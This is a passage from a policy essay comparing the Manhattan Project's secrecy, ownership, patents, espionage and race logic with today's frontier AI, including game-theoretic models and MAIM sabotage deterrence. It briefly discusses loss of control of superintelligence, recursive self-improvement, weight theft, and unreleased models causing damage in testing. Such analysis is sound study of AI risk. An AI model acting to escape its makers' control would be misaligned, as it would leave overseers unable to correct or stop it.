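The strongest claim that this secrecy was valuable concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but George Pegram, the head of the department, sided with Szilard. German physicists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and chose heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

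*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) challenges the usual account of the graphite measurement that Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made in Germany in January 1941. In that account, they erred by leaving air gaps between the graphite bricks and overlooking boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons. According to the paper, American and German scientists both used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so all the wartime measurements were unreliable. The Americans succeeded because they could make graphite from exceptionally pure petroleum coke. Bothe's sample contained more boron than any graphite Fermi considered, and it really was unsuitable for a reactor. A summary from the journal's publisher, EPJ, adds that Germany lacked the petroleum coke to make better graphite.

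If this is right, German scientists would have learned from the American figure that pure graphite was worth looking for, and they might have tried to find it, but they would still have had to obtain it. Even with a working reactor, they would have been a long way from a bomb, and Klaus Gottstein argues that the Germans gave up bomb work because it looked too slow and expensive to help win the war. Secrecy also kept the figure from friendly scientists. British researchers followed the French in preferring heavy water and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

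### Katja Grace's verdict

In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, Katja Grace examined Szilard's case to see whether someone could foresee a dangerous technology and reduce the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and could produce enormously powerful bombs. His patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military. His campaign against publication was more successful and probably slowed the German project on average, but this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

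Grace also doubts the importance of the letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in 1939. The letter led to the Uranium Committee, but the committee does not appear to be why the American programme later accelerated. Wellerstein attributes the acceleration to a British report of 1941.

Wellerstein considers the campaign to restrict publication Szilard's most important contribution, because it created a system of review that the government later took over and the army turned into military secrecy. The physicists who began the review expected it to be temporary. Zaidi and Dafoe, in work that Hatz reviews, warn that secrecy can damage deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation requires. In 1940, for example, the chairman of the Uranium Committee proposed leaving Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting because the subject was secret, although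 they were doing the research.

### AI laboratories that withhold models and methods

In 1939 the physicists failed to agree on secrecy across borders in peacetime, but in 1940 they succeeded within one country as war approached it. People can draw opposite lessons for AI from these events, both accurate but incomplete. Someone might conclude from the 1940 success that researchers who understand a danger can agree to keep it to themselves, or from the 1939 failure that a single refusal makes such agreements useless.

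War seems to have been the most important cause of the change. French, German and British scientists stopped publishing when it began, without a committee like Breit's. War cannot be a strict requirement, since biologists voluntarily paused some research in peacetime before the Asilomar conference of 1975. Breit also benefited because almost every important American physics paper had to go through a few journals.

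AI laboratories in 2026 have only some of these advantages. The laboratories are few, but the White House accord leaves each company to decide on its own releases, and a company doesn't need a journal editor's approval to release a model. Chinese developers compete with the signatories, and some developers already publish their weights. Any of them could publish while others hold back, as Joliot-Curie did. The companies also fear one another's progress, whereas by 1940 the American physicists mostly feared Germany's.

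Some secrecy is easier for AI companies than it was for the physicists because their incentives differ. A physicist in 1939 gained credit and funding by publishing, so holding back a paper was a sacrifice. An AI company usually protects its income by keeping its methods and weights secret, and it would do so even if they were harmless. But withholding a finished model from customers is a sacrifice, particularly if a rival sells a similar one, and is much closer to what Szilard asked of the Paris team.

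Two technical differences between fission research and AI also affect how much withholding can achieve. The Paris and Columbia groups were only weeks apart, and either could measure the neutrons without the other's help. A rival without a frontier model's weights needs a great deal of compute to train an equivalent, so withholding the weights may gain more time, unless someone steals them. A training method is more like the neutron measurement, because another laboratory may find it independently. Also, unlike an unpublished paper, an unreleased model can do damage, as Anthropic's testing incidents showed.

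The physicists' experience suggests that withholding results can gain some time, especially when the laboratories are in one country and face a common threat. It gives little reason to think that rival companies, or companies in rival countries, could rely on a voluntary agreement for long. Szilard could not force Joliot-Curie to wait or compensate him for waiting, and a group of AI laboratories would need to be able to do at least one of these with a competitor that refused to join.

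## Who owned and ran the Manhattan Project

By 1942 the United States government had the authority and money Szilard had lacked. That September the Army took over atomic research from a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), and put General Groves in charge. He sat on a four-man Military Policy Committee with an admiral and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Companies and universities did most of the work, but the government held nearly all the powers that make up control of a technology.

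| Power | Who held it in the Manhattan Project |
|---|---|
| Owning the asset | The government owned the plants, the fissile material and most of the patents |
| Appointing those in charge | The Army appointed Groves, who chose Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos. Companies chose their own plant managers |
| Directing the work | Groves set the goals and the timetable. DuPont directed plutonium production |
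| Vetoing a release | The president, advised by the Secretary of War and a small committee |
| Holding the physical inputs | The government, which had first claim on scarce materials and, with Britain, controlled most of the world's rich uranium ore |
| Funding | The government |
| Distributing the benefits | The government decided who could use the knowledge and the patents |

### Universities and companies under contract

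The University of California operated Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, but had little to do with setting it up. By January 1943, when the OSRD proposed a contract, the project had already picked the site, the equipment and the staff. Seidel's *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* suggests that the contract was an afterthought. Groves had wanted the scientists to work as Army officers, but some he needed, including Rabi, balked at joining a military laboratory. As a compromise, the university employed them as civilians, on the understanding that they would become officers no earlier than 1944.

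Groves also chose the director, Oppenheimer, although Lawrence, the university's most prominent physicist, strongly disagreed. The university's governing board did not know what the laboratory was for. Robert Underhill, who negotiated on the board's behalf, heard only that it would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. The laboratory grew to a couple of thousand people and had cost $74 million by the end of 1945. The university had experience in running research, but its main contribution was to serve as a civilian employer that scientists were willing to work for.

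The University of Chicago ran the Metallurgical Laboratory, where Fermi's team developed the first reactor. In autumn 1942, Groves asked DuPont, a chemical company that had built huge explosives plants in the First World War, to turn this research into plutonium factories. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, a group of its best engineers spent a week reviewing the Chicago work and thought the odds of regular production in 1945 were poor.

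DuPont accepted anyway, but it took no profit because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War. The government paid its costs plus a fee of one dollar, protected it against losses and kept all the patent rights. In return, DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work. The Chicago scientists became its advisers, which many of them resented at first. DuPont therefore had more say over daily work than either university did, even though it owned none of the project.

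DuPont also kept the power to leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find another company to run Hanford, its plutonium site in Washington State, and it left the following year despite a plea from the Secretary of War. In 1950, when the government wanted new reactors in South Carolina, DuPont agreed to build them only if it had full responsibility for the work and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required it.

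Other companies ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. One was Union Carbide, which had refused in 1939 to risk its stockholders' money on Szilard's graphite, but at Oak Ridge the government took the financial risk.

### Where the money went

By the end of 1945 the project had cost $1.89 billion, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge accounted for 63 per cent of this, Hanford for 21 per cent and Los Alamos for 4 per cent. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 per cent went on plants for making fissile material, and that nearly three-quarters of the total paid for construction and other start-up costs. He sees the project as mainly industrial. Oppenheimer told Congress much the same in 1945, saying that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no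 atomic bomb".

The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the war.

The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but turnover was high, and Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war. A fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month, and three resigned for every one the company dismissed. Those who resigned gave reasons such as illness, poor working conditions and better jobs elsewhere.

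Getting from the discovery of fission to a working bomb took six and a half years, which Ord divides by how committed the government was. The government was not seriously involved for the first half-year. It then spent about $15 million over three years, and more than a hundred times as much over the next three. Fermi and Szilard worked on fission throughout and already feared a German bomb in 1939, so talent and urgency alone did not produce the rapid progress of the last three years. But other things changed besides funding. The British report of 1941 had shown that a bomb needed much less uranium than American scientists had supposed, and Groves was a far more effective manager than the committee before him.

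The government could also afford to underestimate costs and to back methods that might fail. The British report estimated that a uranium separation plant would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times that. Because nobody knew which method would work best, the Army paid for several ways of separating uranium, and for a plutonium bomb in case uranium failed. The United States dropped one bomb of each type, three days apart. Few charities could survive costs forty times their estimate, let alone pay for the alternatives as well.

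### Patents as a means of control

In the summer of 1942 President Roosevelt ordered officials to control as much of the project as possible through patents. The Manhattan District, the Army's atomic organisation, described how this worked in an official history (1946). Many early research contracts had let a company or university keep its inventions, as long as the government could use them for defence. Officials then renegotiated these contracts, with retroactive effect, so that the government alone decided who would own each invention. Consultants had to sign over their inventions before they learned anything about the project.

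The government was less strict about the use of inventions outside atomic energy. A company that brought its own expertise could often keep a licence to use an invention in its ordinary business. At Hanford, DuPont refused to accept even a duty to report inventions.

By the end of 1946 the project's patent lawyers had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 patent applications. They had filed about 1,250 of these applications with the American patent office, which kept them secret. Wellerstein calculates that these filings were equivalent to 1.5 per cent of all applications filed in the country in 1946.

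Randal Picker (2014), a law professor, agrees with Wellerstein that the government wanted patents mainly to control the atomic field after the war. In a radio interview carried by WVIA (2008), Wellerstein called the patenting effort an attempt to get "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". A patent would not have stopped an enemy from building a bomb, but officials worried that someone else might patent an important invention first, or that scientists might use patents to influence what the government did with their work.

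Szilard hoped that owning the rights to the first reactors would give him more influence over how officials ran the project. Groves told him to sign them over or leave. According to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, Szilard signed because he thought he could do even less from outside.

The government had more trouble securing the plutonium patents, because Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had done the basic work before signing a federal contract. The inventors, the University of California and the OSRD all wanted the patents, and the dispute lasted until the 1950s, when the government paid each inventor $100,000. A contractor could therefore resist federal ownership of a discovery it had made before signing, but even then it got a share of the money and no control over plutonium.

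In *Patenting the bomb* (2008), Wellerstein calls the patent programme an improvised attempt at legal control. It now looks inadequate and perhaps unnecessary, but patents were one of the few legal tools available in 1942, and Congress did not pass a law specifically on atomic energy until 1946.

### Secrecy and espionage

Groves divided the project into compartments, so that people knew only what they needed for their own jobs. Even the patent lawyers needed special clearance to see inventions from outside their own part of the project. For the most sensitive inventions, only the head of a group, one assistant and a few officials in Washington could handle the papers. The compartments protected secrets and also made objections less likely, because most workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

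Despite the project's secrecy, two physicists at Los Alamos each gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. They were Klaus Fuchs, a German who came with the British team in August 1944, and Theodore Hall, a young American. A Soviet source later put the total material passed at about 10,000 typed pages, and historians often estimate that it saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to "the good of the world" worked better on physicists than offers of money.

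The government could reveal a secret by trying to withhold it. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, to settle what scientists could talk about. The first version mentioned by mistake that by-products can "poison" a reactor. The editors removed the sentence from the second version, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised it must be important.

Ord concludes that even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's should expect rivals to learn its key ideas between two months and two years after a breakthrough. He therefore warns against leaving safety work until the end. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including an established spy network and many sympathisers in the West, but thinks a belief in open technology might motivate similar leaks today.

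The range is a rough guide. A summary of the British report of July 1941 reached Moscow that September, but Soviet scientists did not learn that plutonium could fuel a bomb until 1943, nearly three years after American physicists worked it out. After it had the design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and it did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who stole an AI training method would have similar work left to do, but someone who stole model weights would not, so stealing weights could shorten a developer's lead by more than Fuchs shortened the American one.

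### The scientists and the decision to use the bomb

Roosevelt decided in 1941 that a small group of senior officials would handle atomic policy. Bush then told the scientists not to discuss it and to concentrate on making the bomb. Ord considers this a serious mistake, because some of the scientists had thought much harder about the consequences than the politicians had. Bohr, for example, wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race. By Ord's account he won over Roosevelt in 1944, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea outright.

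In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up an Interim Committee to advise the new president, Harry Truman, on using the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. Its members were officials and science administrators. A Scientific Panel advised the committee and consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. The Nuclear Museum says one purpose of the panel was to calm the growing discontent among the project's scientists. The committee also met the heads of DuPont, Union Carbide and two other contractors, who told it that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in building production plants.

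On 31 May Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it on them. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the others objected that the bomb might fail, or that Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. They recommended dropping it without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

When Compton told the Chicago scientists what the committee had concluded, seven of them, including Szilard and Seaborg, wrote a reply under the chairmanship of the physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that neither secrecy nor buying up uranium could protect the United States for more than a few years. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome its head start and eight to ten to draw level. The report argued that only an international agreement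 could prevent an arms race, and that other countries would be less likely to trust a nation that had suddenly used an atomic bomb on a city. It therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

The Franck Report argued that if an international agreement was impossible, the arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the bomb, so the country should keep the bomb secret longer to build a larger lead.

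The report originally said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". A military censor changed this in ink to a milder phrase about "considerations, merely, of military tactics". The Scientific Panel disagreed with the report and concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. On 21 June the Interim Committee accepted the panel's view.

Szilard then organised a petition to Truman, and he and 69 others signed the version dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, recalls that scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had been meeting to discuss the political implications of atomic energy. The signatories asked Truman to consider the danger of an arms race, and not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the full terms of surrender and refused them. According to Ord, the petition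 never reached Truman.

The scientists had little formal influence and disagreed with one another. The four who could speak to the committee supported its recommendation, so it is hard to tell whether a united group would have changed the outcome. None of the scientists had a veto, but Stimson could veto targets, and he took Kyoto off the list because of its cultural importance.

### A "Manhattan Project for AI" owned by a nonprofit

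Altman's 2015 phrase gets the history wrong if it is meant as a precedent for nonprofit control. Two universities, one public and one private, ran major laboratories, and DuPont ran Hanford for a fee of one dollar. Although these organisations worked without profit, none of them owned what it made or could stop the president from using it.

The government probably had the final say because it was paying for a weapon in wartime and was bound to want control of it. Only a government would have funded the project, which needed enormous sums, scarce materials and factories that might turn out to be useless, and had nothing to sell.

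Frontier AI also needs a great deal of money and scarce equipment, but because customers pay for AI, a developer can raise money from investors instead of the state. A huge AI project therefore doesn't have to be under government control. This doesn't help a nonprofit much, because investors and suppliers of compute can ask for powers over it in return, as Musk did at OpenAI in 2017.

Altman may have meant only that a large group of talented people should work together urgently. On this reading, the nonprofit was his own addition, and he was making no claim about who controlled the bomb. The comparison is then fairly accurate, but it is no longer an argument about control, because a state, a company or a charity can all assemble talented people and get them to work quickly. The case for nonprofit ownership of AI would need other evidence.

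Even this modest version leaves out most of what made the Manhattan Project work. Ord calculates that all the scientific research, including Los Alamos, made up about 8 per cent of the cost. A founder who copies only the talent and the urgency still has to find the equivalent of the other 92 per cent, and whoever provides it will have a strong claim to a share of control. The project's urgency came from the fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

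The history offers some support for one part of Altman's plan. Scientists who would not work for the Army agreed to work for the University of California, and a nonprofit might similarly attract AI researchers who don't want to work for a large company. But the university could recruit the scientists without controlling the laboratory or even knowing what it was for. So a nonprofit's ability to attract staff is weak evidence that it has the final say.

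### Petitioning and leaving

Scientists who objected in 1945 could write to officials or resign, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did, but they could do little else. They could not take the work elsewhere because the government owned the patents and the fissile material, and secrecy rules covered what they had learned. A young scientist who left might also lose his exemption from the draft. Szilard's decision to give up his patent rights rather than leave makes sense in these circumstances, since there was no other American bomb project to join.

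AI researchers have more power over their employers than the Manhattan Project's scientists had, because they can move to a competitor, and a company that loses many of them at once may be unable to continue. This is why OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman in 2023 after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

AI researchers today don't necessarily have more power over the technology than the Manhattan Project's scientists did. A researcher who leaves one company in protest and joins another helps the second company build much the same thing. Staff can use the threat of leaving to demand faster development as easily as more caution, and those who own shares have a financial reason to want the company to grow. Szilard's petition failed, but he addressed it to the one person who could have stopped the bombing.

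Researchers' threat to leave also works only while they have several employers to choose from. If a government merged the leading AI companies into a single secret programme, researchers who disagreed with its decisions would be in much the same position as Szilard.

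## The argument from a race with a rival

People who want the American government to lead a single large AI programme usually point to a rival. Their argument runs:

1. A rival is close to a decisive technology.
2. Whoever gets it first will gain a lasting advantage.
3. Only a concentrated national effort can get there first.
4. The state should therefore mount one.

The rival was Germany in the 1940s, and in arguments about AI it is nearly always China. The case for an urgent, state-run program needs all three premises. If the rival is far behind, there is time for a slower approach. If a lead would soon disappear, it may not be worth the risks of rushing. If private companies can win by themselves, the state doesn't have to run the program.

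### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

The best-known official proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted for the report. The commission defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

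The commission suggests that the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Secretary of Defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement. The Manhattan Project had a similar first claim on scarce materials. But the commission doesn't mention in its recommendation who would own the resulting AI, whereas the 1940s contracts gave the government ownership of almost everything.

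It also offers little support for the first premise. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report as calling the two countries "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology. That judgement is about advanced technologies in general. China could be level with the United States in most of them without being close to AGI, or even trying to build it.

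The Energy Secretary used the phrase "Manhattan Project 2", which Gibbons quotes, on a visit to Oak Ridge in February 2025. That November President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific AI models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments in robotic laboratories.

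The order lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. It gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 problems in these fields and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of those problems. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) describes the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science.

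The order provides no money. It directs agencies to set up research fellowships, prize competitions and other funding, but only as far as Congress pays for them, and it names no sums. It also leaves the Energy Secretary to work out who will own inventions that companies make with the platform. Despite the comparison in the order's opening paragraph, the Genesis Mission is a plan for using AI in science, not for building AGI or taking over the companies that might build it.

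### The German bomb that did not exist

The first premise was false in the 1940s, although the people who acted on it had good reason to believe it. Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed most of the research over to civilians. German scientists never got a reactor to work.

The Americans did not know this until late 1944. Groves had set up an intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and find out how far German scientists had got. In November its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a German colleague had left behind in Strasbourg. They showed that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb.

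The Manhattan Project continued even though Germany had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined only because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Germany from using one. When he heard that the Germans had given up, he resigned, and he left in December 1944. By his later account, most of the colleagues he spoke to stayed because of scientific curiosity, and others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. He also recalled hearing Groves say in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

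Starting the project was still reasonable, because in 1942 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb. It is harder to justify having no plan to reconsider the project if the German threat proved not to exist. By November 1944 the government had built most of the expensive plants, so finishing the bomb would cost relatively little, and the war with Japan gave it a new reason to finish. Secrecy also limited how many people could ask whether the original reason still held.

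This is a fair warning for an AI programme, because the same causes could easily recur. A national AI project would also spend most of its money early, on data centres and chips, and would find other uses for what it built. If its founders justify it by fear of China, they should decide beforehand what evidence about China would lead them to slow down or stop.

### What the American monopoly was worth

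The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. That was near the low end of what the industrialists had told the Interim Committee to expect, partly because spying had sped up the Soviet program.

During its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs, the United States gained less control over the Soviet Union than one might expect from a decisive weapon. Soviet forces still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The American government also never used force to stop the Soviet bomb programme, although that would have been the most direct way to keep its lead.

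In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept that the bomb gave the United States unparalleled international influence, but argue that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than at any other time in its history. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

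The case that people cite most often for the second premise therefore counts against it. Someone who still believes the premise about AI has to identify a difference that would make a lead in AI last longer. The difference people usually propose is that an AI system may be able to speed up AI research, whereas an atomic bomb could not help design a better bomb.

### How close China is, and whether it is racing

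China is much closer to matching the United States in AI than Germany was to building a bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the view of the analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney that the two countries are probably only months apart. This is a rough judgement from September 2025, and the gap between companies' unreleased systems may be larger.

China can be close to the United States in AI without its government racing to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little sign of this racing in what China says or does in public, and nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost the whole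 story of such a race. Much of the lobbying for policies that treat China as a threat comes from the technology industry, which stands to gain from them.

Official Chinese guidance on AI safety lists loss of control as a risk. Rendall and colleagues also cite a December 2025 *Nature* article on China's plan to lead the world on AI regulation. Two months earlier, however, NBC News had reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

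Public statements are weak evidence of what a secretive government intends, and a government that feared superintelligence might still build it to avoid coming second. The American government has sent mixed signals too. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The first premise is partly right about AI, since China is close in capability, but it is unclear whether China is pursuing the same goal. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

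### Whether a lead in AI would last

The case for a lasting lead depends on what Hendrycks and Khoja call "intelligence recursion", AI research that runs without people. The first country to reach this stage could run huge numbers of AI researchers at machine speed. Even if it began only months ahead, it might reach superintelligence and develop new weapons before its rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja report that in most projections, recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence.

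A lead of a few months could be decisive at the fast end of that range but would be much less valuable at the slow end. If recursion took two years, a rival a few months behind would begin its own long before the leader finished. If the rival could steal the leader's model weights, it would not need to catch up by itself.

Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND expects slower progress, with superintelligence arriving through many small steps, and in some fields well before others (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. Mazarr adds that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual too, and think using AI matters as much as having the best model. But AI already writes most of the leading companies' software, so recursive self-improvement is a more immediate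 possibility than it was when the commission made its recommendation in 2024.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave another reason for wanting a lead. A country that is comfortably ahead can use some of its lead to pause and work on how to control its AI. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a strong position. This is a serious argument for being a year or two ahead, but a lead of a few months leaves little time for a pause, and the race discourages anyone from taking one. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms, and that Washington would want a safety regime once it had won.

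### Whether only the state could win

The third premise was true of the bomb because nobody but the government would have paid for it, but AI companies have customers and investors. Katzke and Futerman put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in today's money. The investors in Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI announced with several partners in 2025, have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. American companies also took the lead in AI without a national programme.

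A government could still help with things that money doesn't easily buy, such as permission to build power stations or protection from foreign spies. But the need for such help supports assistance and regulation at least as much as it supports a state project. The commission itself proposes to rely on contracts with existing companies, on the assumption that they already have most of the necessary expertise.

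### The Manhattan Trap

Suppose that someone accepts all three premises. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence would then make the race self-defeating. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper examines what follows from these assumptions without claiming that either is true.

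The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the American project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Secrecy would not solve this problem, because China would keep pace if its spies got into the project and would have more reason to attack if they didn't. The United States could avoid the risk only if China did not understand the stakes, did not notice the project, or expected to win the race. Katzke and Futerman consider it inconsistent with the argument's assumptions that China would not understand the stakes, and unlikely that it would fail to notice such large data centres. If China expected to win, the race would be very close and leave no time for safety.

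A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built, which would be extremely dangerous if the system could defeat every army in the world. A lead could become decisive only if AI improved very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the makers did keep control, a few officials or executives would have overwhelming power over everyone else in their own country. The usual reason for wanting America to win is to protect liberal democracy, but this concentration of power might end it.

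Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where the first number in each pair is the American one:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, its average payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. Because each side needs only modest confidence in the other, Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect inspection could support an agreement.

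The most serious difficulty is that the result depends on winning alone being worth little. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would do better to hold back only if it thought China more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever China did, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the race this way. Leaders who believe that their engineers can control superintelligence, and that China will not attack, would probably value winning highly enough that racing would not be a trap for them.

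Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational government races. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if it does not, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, it will build its own. An agreement could change that decision by reducing the chance that China builds one to below 10 per cent, but only if inspectors could detect cheating.

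Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a superintelligence project, because it would need enormous data centres and would look different from ordinary civilian AI. That difference is doubtful while companies train their most powerful models to sell to ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

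Other game models also suggest that the answer depends on what governments believe about the risks. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, reports that under certain conditions a moratorium serves a country's own interest. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control.

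The Manhattan Trap is therefore a strong reply to people who say that superintelligence would bring total military dominance and that America must hurry to get it. It is a weaker reply to those who only want America to stay somewhat ahead in a long economic competition, which Katzke and Futerman accept a country can do without racing to superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed another way out in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect powerful countries to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence. If each government knows that the others can do this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in the Cold War, when neither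 superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

A government would start with spying and covert interference in a rival's training runs, and if the rival persisted, it could attack data centres or power supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They propose treating fully autonomous AI research as a line no country should cross. Governments would also discuss their limits and gradually add inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage would work for some years, until countries could agree on a more stable arrangement.

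Mazarr mainly objects that the threat is not credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory, and neither is likely to start a war over uncertain intelligence about a rival's software. A country that rushed to build superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack. If governments did take the threat seriously, each would be almost paranoid about the other, and a misunderstanding could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that it is hard to see what a rival has achieved.

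Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race, and that governments would be more likely to attack by mistake without agreed limits and warnings. They compare vague limits on AI to American warnings about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which seem to deter rivals without stating exactly what would provoke a response. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about unclear thresholds, but it doesn't show that a president would order a strike on a nuclear-armed country to stop a research project. The American government didn't attack the Soviet nuclear program even in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with.

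The Cold War comparison is also weaker than the name suggests. As Mazarr points out, mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference but say their case rests on the features of AI. Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects its infrastructure and avoids falling far behind. Such promises would be hard to trust, but breaking them would require a deliberate decision.

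A secret national AI programme would fit badly with both proposals. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to remain visible to rivals and advise against protecting them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr thinks a conventional attack would fail partly because AI infrastructure is spread over many places. If a government gathered its best researchers and chips at a few guarded sites, as Groves did, its rival would be more alarmed and would need to destroy fewer targets.

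## State monopoly: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and proposals to nationalise AI

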